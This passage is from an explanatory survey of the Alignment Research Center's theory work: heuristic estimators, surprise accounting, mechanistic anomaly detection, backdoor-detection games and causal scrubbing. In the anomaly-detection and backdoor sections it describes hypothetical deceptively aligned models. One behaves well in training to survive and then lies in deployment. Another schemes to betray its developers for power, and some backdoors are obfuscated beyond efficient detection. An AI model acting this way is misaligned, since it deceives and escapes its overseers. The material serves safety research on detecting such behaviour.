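The average of a square can't be negative, so the estimate of −1.2 shows that cumulant propagation fails the requirement to respect proofs, though it has the other five properties. Rounding the estimate up to 0 would lose information and break linearity. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. For missing higher-order cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no similar fix that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

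### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

An estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs and still behave unreasonably, so ARC looked for further conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory, where someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

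One version, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments Π′ are among the arguments Π. In the square-root example, the estimate after seeing only the digit for √101 is 90.5. An estimator with that information should also give 90.5 as its best guess of what the estimate will be once the digit for √102 is in, even though the answer turns out to be 90. A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires that an estimate of some other quantity X, made from part of Π, should not help to predict the error in Y. If it did, the estimate of Y should already have used it.

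The Alignment Research Center found both conditions hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required answer, even if its other estimates were not sensible. The conditions also apply only to expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so they give little help to someone still trying to write that code.

ARC therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over many expressions Y. Under this condition, called accuracy, E[(Y − G(Y | Π))X] = 0 for each predictor X that the arguments supply. Linear regression has this property, but its coefficients may be impossible to compute in practice. One test case was the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero, which is a sum over all the ways of pairing them off. For four variables it is

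Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3),

and the number of terms explodes as n grows. Two arguments might each supply a part of the sum that is easy to compute. Combining them by regression depends on how much the parts overlap, and an efficient general method for that would also solve 3SAT, a standard problem for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm.

Accuracy also conflicted with ARC's sense of a good estimate. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, so it can't be negative if no entry is. But a regression that combines estimates based on the row sums, the column sums and the total can give a negative estimate for such a matrix. A natural alternative multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the one based on the total. Its estimates are never negative for these matrices, but it isn't accurate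 in the required sense. ARC gave up on accuracy and left open how to formalise the principle. It turned to modelling activations directly and then, with the matching sampling principle, to a goal that doesn't require defining a good argument.

### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that there are explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle holds that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to discover why. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the principle into a conjecture about circuits.

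The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and for a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 5, the expected number of hits among 1,024 inputs is about 32, and the chance of no hits is around 1 in 100 trillion. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

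ARC conjectures that there is a fast program that checks a circuit using a short string of advice. Some advice string would make the program accept each circuit that has the property, but for 99% of random circuits no advice string would. The advice serves as the explanation, although the conjecture doesn't guarantee that it will describe any recognisable structure. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a far stronger claim under which every unsatisfiable logical formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability.

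An earlier draft used circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without using any advice. In the reversible version, an exception may be far too rare for sampling to find.

ARC's Jacob Hilton has clarified how outrageous a coincidence must be for the principle to apply. Ten bits can specify any of about 1,000 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten will happen by luck, and the principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for them. It applies when such coincidences are much more common than that. A 2025 reply, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

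The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a trained network as its real example of a coincidence, because the network's error on the training data is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain all of that gap, so it can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as that features are directions in activation space. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction. This matters less to circuit analysts, because an account of one circuit is useful even if the rest of the network has no explanation.

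### Surprise accounting

Some explanations are better than others. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit can prove that it always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues accept this as an explanation, but a bad one, because it doesn't show why all 2ⁿ checks give the same result. They suggest a rough score that rises as an argument makes the behaviour more likely and falls as the argument gets longer.

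ARC later developed this into surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. An explanation's surprise measures how many times something in it worked out for no apparent reason. An explanation is better when the total surprise is lower.

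ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two tree-shaped halves, each made of seven AND and OR gates with some NOT gates among them, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
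| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so the behaviour carries 256 × log₂ 2 = 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR of two random bits is TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

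Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the first layer, exactly one input of every pair passes through a NOT gate, so counterparts start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. At later layers, either both inputs pass through a NOT gate or neither does. ARC has not yet assumed anything about which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, so its estimate of the correlation halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Two unbiased bits with this correlation are both FALSE with probability ¼ × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the OR is TRUE with probability 0.78125. Specifying this NOT-gate pattern for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, so the total falls by only 0.08 bits.

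The next step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds one bit for each of the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half computes the exact negation of the top. Anything OR its negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains. The explanation is now a proof, but an explanation can score well without being one. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be that its output looks random.

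A score like this also helps researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by drawing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so any further structure would be a fluke. In general, if the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This would be useful to circuit analysts, who usually can't tell whether a neater account of their circuit exists.

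They also ask whether a lookup table explains a network that has memorised facts. Under surprise accounting, it does, but every entry adds to the number of bits the explanation needs. A table for the circuit above would list 256 outputs and need 256 bits, no better than having no explanation, while the account based on De Morgan's laws needs 23. If a network has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no facts, a table of 1,000 bits is the best possible explanation. But if all but ten of the facts follow a rule that takes 20 bits to state, the table is a poor explanation, because the rule and a list of the exceptions need only about 98 bits together.

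The method is easier to apply to this example than to a trained network. There is no agreed count of the coincidences in an explanation of a curve detector, although everyone can agree that choosing between AND and OR is worth one bit. The NOT-gate step also suggests a problem for automatic search. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent on the total surprise, adjusting the explanations' free parameters while the network is training, perhaps much as researchers fit sparse autoencoders. A search that takes the most promising small step would have had almost no basis for choosing the account with the NOT gates, even though the best explanation was built on it.

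### Statistics and logic in one language

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left unconvinced by the basic idea of heuristic arguments. He thought they joined two separate things, statistical independence and logical deduction. Mathematicians use statistical guesses to choose conjectures and logic to prove them, but Vaintrob saw no sign that one formal language could contain both. He compared this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists, though no grand theory unites the two subjects. In his view, ARC's favourite examples, such as the twin primes, were cases where statistics and logic happened to apply together.

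He partly withdrew the criticism soon after ARC published its conjecture, following a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had been missing the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 because part of it tests cases of a true theorem, which is a logical reason. Another might almost never output a string of 100 zeros because its last stage scrambles the bits like a random function, which is a statistical reason. Explaining every surprising circuit requires both kinds of reason and a way to combine them. Even the eight-input circuit requires both, since the bit used on the OR gate gives a probability and the bits used on matching the gates give a proof.

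Vaintrob kept several of his objections. He still thinks the twin-prime example misleads mathematicians about ARC's aims, and he wants more work on specific systems and less on universal questions of logic. He also expects cryptography to set a hard limit, because a circuit can behave surprisingly for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. This limit doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exist. But a method for checking real networks would also have to find the advice, which is one reason ARC wants to build explanations during training, before the reasons for a network's behavior can become hidden.

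Vaintrob's original doubt also applies to the unfinished part of the theory. Cumulant propagation handles the statistics well enough, but it fails to respect proofs. It can give an estimate of −1.2 for a square, even though a line of algebra shows that a square can't be negative. Vaintrob now accepts that a language combining statistics and proofs is worth looking for. The estimator that Christiano and colleagues asked for in 2022 would be one, but ARC hasn't found it yet.

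## The theory of detecting backdoors and abnormal mechanisms

In 2021 ARC hoped to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator by asking why the reporter's answers were consistent. A year later it had found a more direct use for explanations that didn't need a reporter. Researchers would explain why the predictor normally forecasts a safe-looking diamond, then check whether that explanation still holds when the predictor makes the same forecast about a new plan. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

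### The normal reason for a regularity

Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, set out the method in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method starts from trusted data, meaning situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On these inputs, the predictor's output follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next.

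ARC's next step is to explain the pattern in terms of the weights and the distribution of inputs. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras record light reflected from an arrangement of atoms, and that the picture is stable because the arrangement is. It is also true that the predictor forecasts stable diamonds because training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds are stable, but that explanation identifies nothing inside the network that anyone could check on a new input.

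When the predictor forecasts that a new plan will leave a diamond on camera, the method checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures still match, but only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras, they no longer record light from the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the atoms in the same arrangement. If a robber's action kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks we could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

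In symbols, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted data. For a new input x*, MAD asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input in the usual way, or an innocuous one in an unusual way. MAD looks for unusual processing.

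ARC planned to use heuristic explanations here, though Christiano thought that Redwood Research's causal scrubbing might also work.

### When there are many normal reasons

A messy network may have thousands of reasons for forecasting a stable picture. One of them may be tampering, which can have a small probability even on carefully chosen, trusted data. Under a worst-case rule that ARC proposed, people pick a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for on the trusted data. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour counts as "plausibly good". The method flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to explain the network's behaviour on it.

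Suppose four mechanisms account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, and ε is 1%. A plausibly good set can leave out the 0.5% mechanism but none of the others. The method therefore flags any input that relies on the 0.5% mechanism and accepts the rest, without anyone having to know which mechanism is tampering.

The method gives false alarms if the normal reasons are divided too finely. With a billion equally common mechanisms and an ε of one in a billion, a plausibly good set can omit any one of them, so the method flags ordinary inputs. ARC considered this manageable. The method would fail completely if it could build sets case by case, because some plausibly good set would then always exclude the new input. To avoid this, choosing a set has to be more like picking terms from a sum.

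A more serious problem arises when the AI does something new and good. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, and the AI later stops a robber in a new way, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the method may flag this just as it would flag tampering. Christiano tentatively proposed using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the AI stops a robber, the sensors agree because the diamond is there, but if a robber fakes both readings, they agree because of the faking. The method would check whether the sensors agree on the new input for the same reason as on the trusted data. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

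### Deceptive alignment as an anomaly

Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve a model's average behaviour on its training inputs but give no good guarantee about the worst case. Christiano hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would also help with the worst case. He imagined a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion.

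The same parts of the network produce both honest and false answers. In training, the model's decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, but in deployment they vary with its strategy. A method that could separate these two sources of variation would flag the false answers, and the developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged input. They would need another safeguard if a shutdown would be catastrophic or if nobody could judge the flagged answer.

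### Backdoors as a test problem

Christiano thought existing models posed hard anomaly-detection problems, although they don't pose hard cases of ELK. The first he proposed was detecting backdoors. Researchers train a network to do an ordinary task and also to give an abnormally large output on certain trigger inputs. When an input produces a large output, the detector must decide whether the backdoor caused it.

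A backdoored network has two clearly different mechanisms for the same output, and researchers know which one produces it on each input, so they can score any detection method. They can also create examples in very small networks. The test becomes much harder if the defender has to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. Christiano wrote that being confident the defender could reliably win this version would meaningfully change his view of how well people can tell mechanisms apart.

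He also offered these problems to interpretability researchers, who he thought would benefit from "downstream" tasks that show whether they are making progress. Some of his examples involve mechanisms that arise naturally in language models. When a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the fact, or it may have inferred that the character doesn't know the answer or would lie. A method given many cases of the first kind should flag the second as different. In another example, set in the Game of Life, two sensors on the grid usually detect live cells 200 steps apart because a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, passes one and then the other. The method should flag the occasional cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence.

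Circuit analysts can attempt these tasks, and ARC can score their methods, without either side accepting the other's definition of an explanation. Backdoors are therefore a natural test problem for both, and researchers have since measured detection rates on language models. ARC's own work on the problem in late 2022 covered only the special case in which covariance propagation accurately predicts how much a model's output varies on the training set.

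ARC distinguishes mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) from judging a model "at rest". In the Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received a model and had to decide whether it contained a backdoor, or produce an input that would trigger it. MAD only has to recognise a trigger when one arrives, which Christiano expected to be "radically easier". If inputs are 100 bits long, someone inspecting a model at rest faces 2¹⁰⁰ possible triggers, whereas a runtime detector can analyse the backdoor as it operates on the current input. Recognising triggers is enough whenever developers can immediately block or correct the model's output.

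### The attacker and the defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the runtime task as a game. The game involves a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. F might contain all decision trees up to a certain size, or all networks with a certain architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
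2. The trigger x* comes at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function, can draw more inputs from D, and must accept or reject.

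The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender also wins if it receives an f* that breaks the rules in step 3. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, and the defender could only guess. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already treated that input specially and then remove the special treatment, making the "backdoored" function the more normal of the two.

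In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original function f stands for a model that cooperates everywhere, f* for a deceptively aligned model, and x* for an input from which the deceptive model can tell it is no longer in training. The attacker stands for the training process. The analogy is weakest in its random trigger, since a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. But choosing the trigger at random limits the attacker, and without some limit the defender always loses. ARC hasn't found a limit that is both simple and realistic.

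### Detection with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

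Christiano and colleagues prove that, as the VC dimension grows, the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/VC(F).

The winning method estimates what the original function would have returned on the suspicious input. The defender draws some random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns a new function from those labels. A small sample probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function reflects f even if the defender holds f*. But the sample has to be large enough to learn from. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and rejects the input if the result differs from the output of the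 function it received.

In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and with enough repetitions the method fails with probability at most about 15 × VC(F) × ε. For a VC dimension of 1,000, this bound is 1.5% if ε is one in a million, but it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing if ε is one in a thousand.

Instead of learning, the defender can sample a function from the neighbourhood of the one it received and compare the two functions' answers. This works for nearly the same values of ε. Vaintrob, the critic of heuristic arguments, gave an earlier version of this result. Both methods work because a backdoor with a very small ε makes f* an unusual member of its class, so a more typical function nearby will usually give the original answer.

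This means that a backdoor that triggers rarely enough leaves evidence at runtime. ARC argues that a deceptively aligned model would probably misbehave that rarely, because if it misbehaved more often, it would do so during training, and training would correct it. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

ARC nevertheless doubts that the defence would work on a deceptive model. The method draws new samples to avoid the trigger, which makes sense only if the trigger is random. It also trains new models, which could become deceptive for the same reason as the first. Choosing a more "normal" model may not help either, since pursuing a goal deceptively may be simpler or more general than the alternatives. The exact version of the method also takes exponential time.

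### What a fast defender can do

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some method achieves confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The limit on ε restricts the attacker, and without it even a defender with unlimited time would fail except in trivial cases.

Under a standard definition of learning, a class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can learn any function in the class from random labelled examples, for any distribution of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ̃, the learned rule must be wrong on at most a fraction ε̃ of inputs, and the running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε̃ and 1/δ̃. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learning algorithm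 in the majority vote.

The reverse is false, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random bits that always gives the same answer to the same query. With probability very close to 1 over the choice of oracle, some class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The original example is a little unsatisfying, because any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid backdoor to insert. A modified version lets each function treat one input as a special case, which makes valid backdoors possible. The defender detects them by checking in the function's description whether the given input is the special case. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an example also exists without an oracle, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

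Decision trees are a more natural case in which detection is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, goes left or right based on its value, and outputs the label on the leaf it reaches. The theorem covers trees whose number of leaves is at most polynomial in n, and it assumes all inputs are equally likely. Under those conditions, the class is efficiently defendable by a method that draws no samples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defender follows the given input to its leaf and rejects if the leaf is too deep.

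Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one, the two paths check at most a + b bits. Every input that shares those bits with the trigger also gets different answers from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a thousand. The trigger is also a random input, so a is almost always below 20. Then b is greater than 20, and the defender catches the backdoor.

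Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it uses how the function computed this particular output. It is the part of the paper closest to circuit analysis. But a neural network has no single number like depth that reveals an unusual computation.

The obvious generalisation, checking whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare on random data, fails even for Boolean formulas, which are built from AND, OR and NOT. Thomas Read, whom the paper thanks, found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger but on only 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. A mechanistic defence might therefore first have to find a good way to rewrite the function. Circuit analysts do something similar when they replace neurons with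 sparse autoencoder features before looking for a circuit.

### Obfuscation and the case for watching training

The paper's impossibility result relies on the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Such an obfuscator is a program that scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. This holds even for ε = 2⁻ⁿ, when f and f* differ only on the trigger. In that case, a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than random guessing.

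So a finished model can, in principle, contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect, even when the defender is given the trigger. The model still contains enough evidence for a defender with unlimited time to win the same game almost always, because 2⁻ⁿ is tiny compared with 1/VC(F).

Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no fast method can work on every network. The theorem doesn't rule out success on the networks that training produces. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation, but finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since trained networks remain largely obscure to interpretability researchers. Much is unknown about the classes between those that are easy to defend and those that are impossible to defend. For example, Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size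 circuits of only logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Under a standard assumption, these circuits are not efficiently learnable, so a defence would need something other than fast learning.

The impossibility result applies to a defender who sees only the finished function. The attacker relies on a secret that would let the defender detect the trigger easily. Developers who train a model are better placed than this defender because they can record the training data and every change to the weights. ARC has suggested studying whether fast detection becomes possible in a version of the game where the defender sees a trace of the attacker's computation.

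This is why ARC wants to watch training. Under a plan that ARC researcher Mike Winer explained in June 2026, each time the model learns something, the developers would add it to the advice they give a mechanistic estimator. For instance, the model might learn that a certain compound makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the estimator also receives that fact, its estimate of the risk of catastrophe can account for the danger, even if no human knows about the compound. ARC says that arguments from cryptography suggest extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but that extracting them during training seems likely to be possible. No one has yet proved that a record of training is enough.

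### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Two mechanisms might be impossible to distinguish even when nobody has tried to hide anything. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random a below the number n and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes always pass, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for a different reason. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus one) all happen to divide 560.

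In the analogy, a prime stands for a vault with a real diamond, a Carmichael number for a vault with faked sensors, and the Fermat test for the predictor. Someone who knew only the Fermat test might use it to search for a large prime with some rare property and end up with a Carmichael number instead. The test's result depends on the factors of n but doesn't reveal them. In that sense, the predictor has no latent knowledge of whether the diamond is real, so even honest answers from it couldn't tell us.

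Better primality tests distinguish the two cases, so this isn't a true counterexample. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. But the better tests are more complicated than Fermat's, and people used the Fermat test for many years before they found a better one. A training process might likewise find the predictor and miss the discriminator. Christiano estimated a 20% chance or so that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

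If it is false, interpretability has the same problem as MAD. Someone who understood every step of the predictor's computation would still need an efficient way to recognise tampering, and there might be none. If none exists, training a reporter to be honest would fail too. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as building sensors so that fooling them is harder than doing the intended task.

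### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that its larger plans would succeed. His main objection to MAD concerns false alarms. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. The trusted data contains no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence and still exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that such outlandish cases would set off false alarms. He suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set one off, but added that the disagreement might be meaningless, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

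ARC's proposed solution develops Christiano's idea of comparing two sensors. A half-finished deception tends to make sensors disagree. If half of the actions in a cover-up are missing, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't, whereas if half of the actions in an honest defence are missing, the robber may get the diamond but all the cameras will show an empty vault. A predictor could forecast what the cameras would show with various actions removed, and contradictory readings would be a sign of tampering.

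Matolcsi thought this clever but saw several gaps. The number of subsets of actions to check grows exponentially, though he expected that an efficient search could handle this. If an AI hired people to do the tampering, removing some of its actions wouldn't leave the cover-up half finished. The method could also wrongly flag an honest AI. If the robber attacks the cameras too, removing half of the AI's defence lets the robber fake half of them. ARC accepts this last weakness and has no solution.

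Matolcsi also didn't see what the idea had to do with heuristic explanations, because anyone can delete actions or add noise to a model's activations without a theory of explanation. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with this camera". But an honest defence also depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he didn't know whether deleting one of those would make the forecast incoherent.

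ARC often worked on an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers. The task is to detect when a fast, untrusted model would give a different answer, without running the trusted one. Matolcsi doubted that this simplification helped. In his example, the trusted model plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and the untrusted model is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search.

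His objection about deceptive alignment is more fundamental. A scheming model might behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, namely that each action helped it gain power at the time. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover new situations, it may also cover the betrayal. Christiano avoids this problem in his paperclip example by asking what makes the answers vary, but a general method would need a rule for choosing that level of description, and ARC hasn't published one.

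A related worry is that any explanation has to take some facts as given. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains why the data did. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked" can also be taken as given, MAD will never look for the cause of that behaviour. ARC answered this worry in 2026. It now aims to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it is also more ambitious, and ARC can't yet explain even very small trained networks this way.

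In an earlier reply, one ARC researcher said that false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) were among the objections that worried them most. The researcher thought the best argument for ARC's work was that it might produce a theory of explanation that applies convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something, for essentially the same reason an exhaustive mechanistic interpretation would be.

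In his June 2026 overview, Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. He wrote that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about MAD, but ARC has put it "mostly on the back burner" while it tries to understand why models perform well in the first place. Outside ARC, awestover's *MAD Agenda* aims to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

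Christiano gave a similar account that August in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He still believes that explanations will let developers train models on the causes of what they observe, but he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Much could be done without MAD. Developers could use an estimator to predict how likely an investigation of an incident is to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. To cover a takeover that no investigation would detect, developers would have to refer to the diamond itself and not only to what the cameras show, and Christiano says his ideas for doing so are "far from a complete story".

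## Testing circuit explanations with causal scrubbing

Circuit analysts also need a rule for deciding when an explanation accounts for a behaviour. In 2022 they mostly relied on judgement. A typical study switched off the parts thought to be important, checked that performance fell, and left readers to decide how much this proved. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a single procedure for scoring hypotheses about a network. The paper cites ARC's work on heuristic explanations as a strong influence on its view of interpretability, particularly the idea that later arguments can overturn an explanation.

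### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The behaviour being explained has to be an average, usually the network's average loss on some dataset. The researcher draws a graph G of the network's actual computation and a simpler graph I of what the network supposedly computes, then matches each node of I to a node of G.

Such a hypothesis implies that some inputs are interchangeable. If a part of the network matters only because it checks whether a number exceeds 3, then replacing its activation on one input where the number exceeds 3 with its activation on another such input should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

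Here is a small example, adapted from one of Redwood's. A network receives three whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. It outputs 1 if the first or second number exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Part A tests the first number, B tests the second, C processes the third to no effect, and D combines the results. If the researcher has guessed all this correctly, scrubbing the input (5, 6, 7) goes as follows:

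1. Start at the output and draw another input for which D should give the same answer, say (2, 7, 1).
2. For A, draw an input that matches (2, 7, 1) on whether the first number exceeds 3, say (0, 6, 5). A outputs 0.
3. For B, draw an input that matches (2, 7, 1) on whether the second number exceeds 3, say (4, 5, 2). B outputs 1.
4. For C, which the researcher considers unimportant, draw any input.
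5. Let D combine these activations. It outputs 1, which is the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

In a deeper network the procedure keeps working backwards until it reaches the inputs. After many repetitions, the score is

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L_random is the loss when someone shuffles the correct answers. In this example the original error rate is 0. The correct answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, so shuffling gives an error rate of 0.375.

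| Hypothesis | Error rate after scrubbing | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A tests whether the first number exceeds 3, and B whether the second does | 0 | 100% |
| The same, but A tests whether the first number exceeds 4 | 0.10 | 73% |
| Only A matters | 0.25 | 33% |

Under the hypothesis that only A matters, B receives a random input. This causes errors only when the first number is 3 or less, which is half the time. In those cases, the output is wrong half the time.

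The usual ablations replace an activation with zero or its average, which the network may never produce, so any drop in performance could come from the unusual value itself. Redwood Research preferred to swap in an activation from another input, which is realistic but carries no information about the current input.

### Parentheses and induction heads

Researchers first applied causal scrubbing to small transformers, the type of network used for language models. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions in a text.

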